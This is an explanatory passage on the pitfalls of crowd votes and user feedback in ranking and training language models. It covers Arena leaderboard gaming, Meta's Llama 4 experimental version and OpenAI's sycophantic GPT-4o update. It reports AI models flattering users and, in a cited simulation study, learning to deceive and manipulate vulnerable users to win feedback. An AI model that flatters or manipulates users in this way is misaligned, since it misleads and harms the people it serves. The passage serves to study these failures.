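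New votes remove only the part of the gain that was luck, so a version that voters actually prefer keeps its lead. The operators consider this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Whether they are right depends on how well votes measure quality. For example, a developer with 27 versions that are equally accurate but differ in tone would release the one with the most popular tone.

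The operators also said that any developer could test several versions and that they published scores only for models the public could use. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by their first response. He wrote that it did not address developers picking the best score and hiding the others, which gives them a strong incentive to game the ranking.

Developers can also train on what people type into the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. They also trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training examples taken from Arena contests. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, the copy with no Arena data beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time, and the copy with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. The two copies scored almost the same on a general knowledge test, at 66.5% and 65.9% respectively.

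An AI judge decided those contests, so the result doesn't show how much better the models would have done with human voters. But it suggests that a developer can make a model much better at the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask without improving it elsewhere. Those visitors are not typical, as Chiang and colleagues expected most to be enthusiasts and researchers. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

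Old results can distort the ranking too. Singh and colleagues found that the site had stopped showing 205 of 243 models, while its code listed only 47 as retired. They simulated a model that did badly on one kind of task and well on another. When the simulated site retired the model before the second kind of task became common, the order of all the models changed, because the old contests still counted.

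Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models appeared in the ranking, and the operators have since begun selling evaluations to the companies they rank.

### The Llama 4 that people voted for

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* quotes Meta's announcement, which said that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on the site, then called LMArena. That put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta had released a different version for download, which Willison noted after missing it at first.

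The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. A user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* puts it 32nd. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. In these, the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

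In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". AINews reports that Meta told TechCrunch it had experimented with many versions and that this one was "chat optimized". In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* says that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

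The two versions' ranks show that tuning can greatly change how well a model does with voters. Meta did not say what else it had changed, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from emoticons and length. The ranks also don't show that the experimental version was less accurate. But the published score was misleading for developers choosing a model, because they couldn't download the version that earned it.

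### Arena's scale and rules today

LMArena became a company in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. Arena's *$100M in eight months* (June 2026) reports more than 10 million monthly visitors and a total of over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every nine conversations, though some parts of the site may not have voting.

Arena (2026) last updated its ranking rules in April. A developer who wants a score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. The score stays preliminary until the release. Arena removes the model if the public version differs or if the developer doesn't release it within two weeks of the score.

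These rules address what happened with Llama 4. Developers can still test several versions under codenames, and Arena says this lets the public influence which models go ahead. After the 2025 dispute, the operators said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, they would mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

Arena now also ranks agents, using more than votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena uses an AI judge to determine whether a command failed because of the agent's own mistake, which few visitors could tell by looking.

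### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

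OpenAI published two accounts within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to how the model used its memory of users, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

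Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not test for it. The company chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the model.

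The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI measures such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If training taught the model to get thumbs-up clicks by agreeing with people, this would appear as an improvement in the A/B test.

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knew which changes it had made, what its tests had shown and why it had gone ahead, but it was much less certain why the model had become sycophantic. In its "early assessment", each change may have contributed. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had likely increased the sycophancy further. It had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

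The suspected mechanism is plausible, because a modest change in how a developer weights its rewards can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one:

| Weight on main signal | Weight on clicks | Answer with the higher reward | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
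| 80% | 20% | Candid, by 0.4 points | 2% |
| 60% | 40% | Flattering, by 0.2 points | 88% |

The last column assumes that the two answers start out equally likely and that the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. It shows how training amplifies small differences in reward, as it also does with paid raters.

Neither account reports a comparison of the same model trained with and without the clicks, which OpenAI could use to find out whether they were responsible. The first account presents the clicks as a normal part of training, while the second describes them as an additional reward in this update. Both may be true if OpenAI had previously used clicks in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had not used them as an additional reward before. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

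Field cases such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 show real consequences that a laboratory experiment can't, but they rarely isolate one cause, because developers change many things at once and disclose only some of the changes.

OpenAI changed its release process before it had a full explanation. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models early. In its first account, it said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, which would help if people come to regret advice they liked at first.

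### Sycophancy since then

In 2026, contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily were still training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. BullshitBench, a test that Arena reported in March 2026, provides some evidence on other developers' models. It measures whether models object to questions based on nonsense. An invented example is "How often should I oil the columns of a spreadsheet?" Among more than 80 models, the share of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%.

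The best result shows that a model can learn to object to most nonsense, though some models available in 2026 almost never did. But a model may go along with a nonsensical question because it lacks knowledge rather than because it has learned to please. A model could also do well on this test and still tell a user that a reckless business plan is brilliant. A researcher could measure sycophancy more directly by presenting the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and checking whether the model's verdict changes.

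### When only a few users reward manipulation

GPT-4o flattered people generally, but a model could also learn to treat some users differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

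A small example shows why training can favour this. Suppose an honest reply earns 0.5 points from any user, while a manipulative reply earns 1 point from a vulnerable user and loses 1 point from anyone else.

| What the model does | Average reward if 2% of users are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Manipulates everyone | −0.96 |
| Is honest with everyone | 0.50 |
| Manipulates only vulnerable users | 0.51 |

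Targeting vulnerable users raises the average reward by only 0.01 points, but it raises the reward in conversations with them from 0.5 to 1. If the model can recognise these users, training pushes it towards manipulating them. A developer would see only a tiny improvement in average feedback, and a random sample of 100 conversations would include only about two with vulnerable users.

The simulation shows that this kind of feedback is enough to produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it, but it can't show how often this happens in products. Williams and Carroll chose the 2% figure, which would have equalled 10 million ChatGPT users in April 2025. Nobody knows whether the real share of users who would reward manipulation is higher or lower. Real people may react less predictably than simulated ones, give feedback less often, or complain later. Developers also combine user feedback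 with other rewards, which may penalise manipulation.

OpenAI does not say in its accounts whether the GPT-4o update treated vulnerable people differently, so the episode neither confirms nor refutes the simulation. A developer looking for such targeting would have to compare the model's behaviour across different kinds of users instead of relying on averages.

### Users compared with paid raters

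Users know why they asked for something, which paid raters have to guess. Someone who asks for a short apology to a landlord can tell at once whether a draft suits their relationship, while a contractor reading the same prompt has to imagine that relationship. Users also aren't paid by the task, so they have no financial reason to rush.

But users seldom verify answers, and they often ask because they don't know the answer. A person who clicks thumbs-up on a clear explanation of a tax rule may learn months later that it was wrong, after the developer has already recorded the click. Code is an exception when the user runs it straight away. Paid raters are told to check answers, although many say they don't get enough time.

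Users also choose whether to rate an answer. Suppose 1,000 people read a flattering answer. It pleases 300 of them, and 10% of those click thumbs-up. It annoys 200, and 5% of those click thumbs-down. The other 500 don't rate it. The developer sees 30 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 75%, though the answer pleased only 30% of the people who read it. A company that assigns answers to paid raters gets a judgement on every answer, unless the raters can skip tasks.

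Contractors are also easier to correct than users. An auditor can show a contractor a mistaken rating and see whether the next ratings improve. Users have no guidelines to follow, and it would make little sense to tell them they were wrong to like an answer.

Users and raters have different weaknesses, so a developer can use one group to check the other. For example, it could give 500 answers that users liked to raters who have time to look up the facts. If the raters find serious errors in 100 of them, a fifth of the thumbs-up clicks would have rewarded the model for a mistake. The raters could also mark answers that just repeated the user's opinion, although only the user could say whether they wanted agreement.
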